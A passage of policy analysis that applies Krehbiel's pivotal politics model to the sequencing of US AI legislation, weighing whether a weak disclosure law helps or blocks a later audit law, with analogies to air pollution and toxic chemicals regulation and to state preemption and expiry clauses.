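Krehbiel's model gives them a reason to hesitate, because passing a weak law first can make a stronger one harder to pass. In the example above, the filibuster pivot's favourite policy was 1.2, and this senator would accept any bill below 2.4 when the alternative was no law. If Congress passes a disclosure law at step 1, that law becomes the alternative to the next bill. It is only 0.2 away from the senator's favourite, so the senator will reject anything above 1.4. The senator would have voted for a mandatory audit at step 2 before the disclosure law passed, but would vote against it afterwards. Public pressure could also fall after the first law, if Wlezien's thermostat model holds for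 AI.

On the other hand, a first law can change what people want. The first federal law on air pollution, in 1955, did little more than pay for research. Congress built on it during the 1960s and set binding national standards in 1970, by which time officials had evidence, staff and experience. An AI disclosure law could do something similar by producing incident reports and a team able to read them. If those reports alarmed the filibuster pivot enough to move the senator's favourite policy from 1.2 to 1.6, an audit law at step 2 would again win that senator's vote.

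The history of chemical regulation is less encouraging. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 left tens of thousands of existing chemicals on the market without requiring tests. In 1991, a court threw out most of a federal asbestos ban because the law made such bans hard to justify, yet Congress did not overhaul the law until 2016. Congress acted partly because states had begun restricting chemicals themselves and manufacturers wanted national rules.

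How a first AI law treats state laws is therefore especially important. If states can go further than the federal rules, companies will have a reason to return to Congress and ask for uniform rules, and supporters of regulation can demand stronger duties in exchange. A weak law that permanently overrode the states would remove that reason. An expiry date would also help, because the alternative to renewal would be no law, and the senator in the example would again accept anything below 2.4. But if Congress failed to agree on a renewal, the country would be back at step 0.
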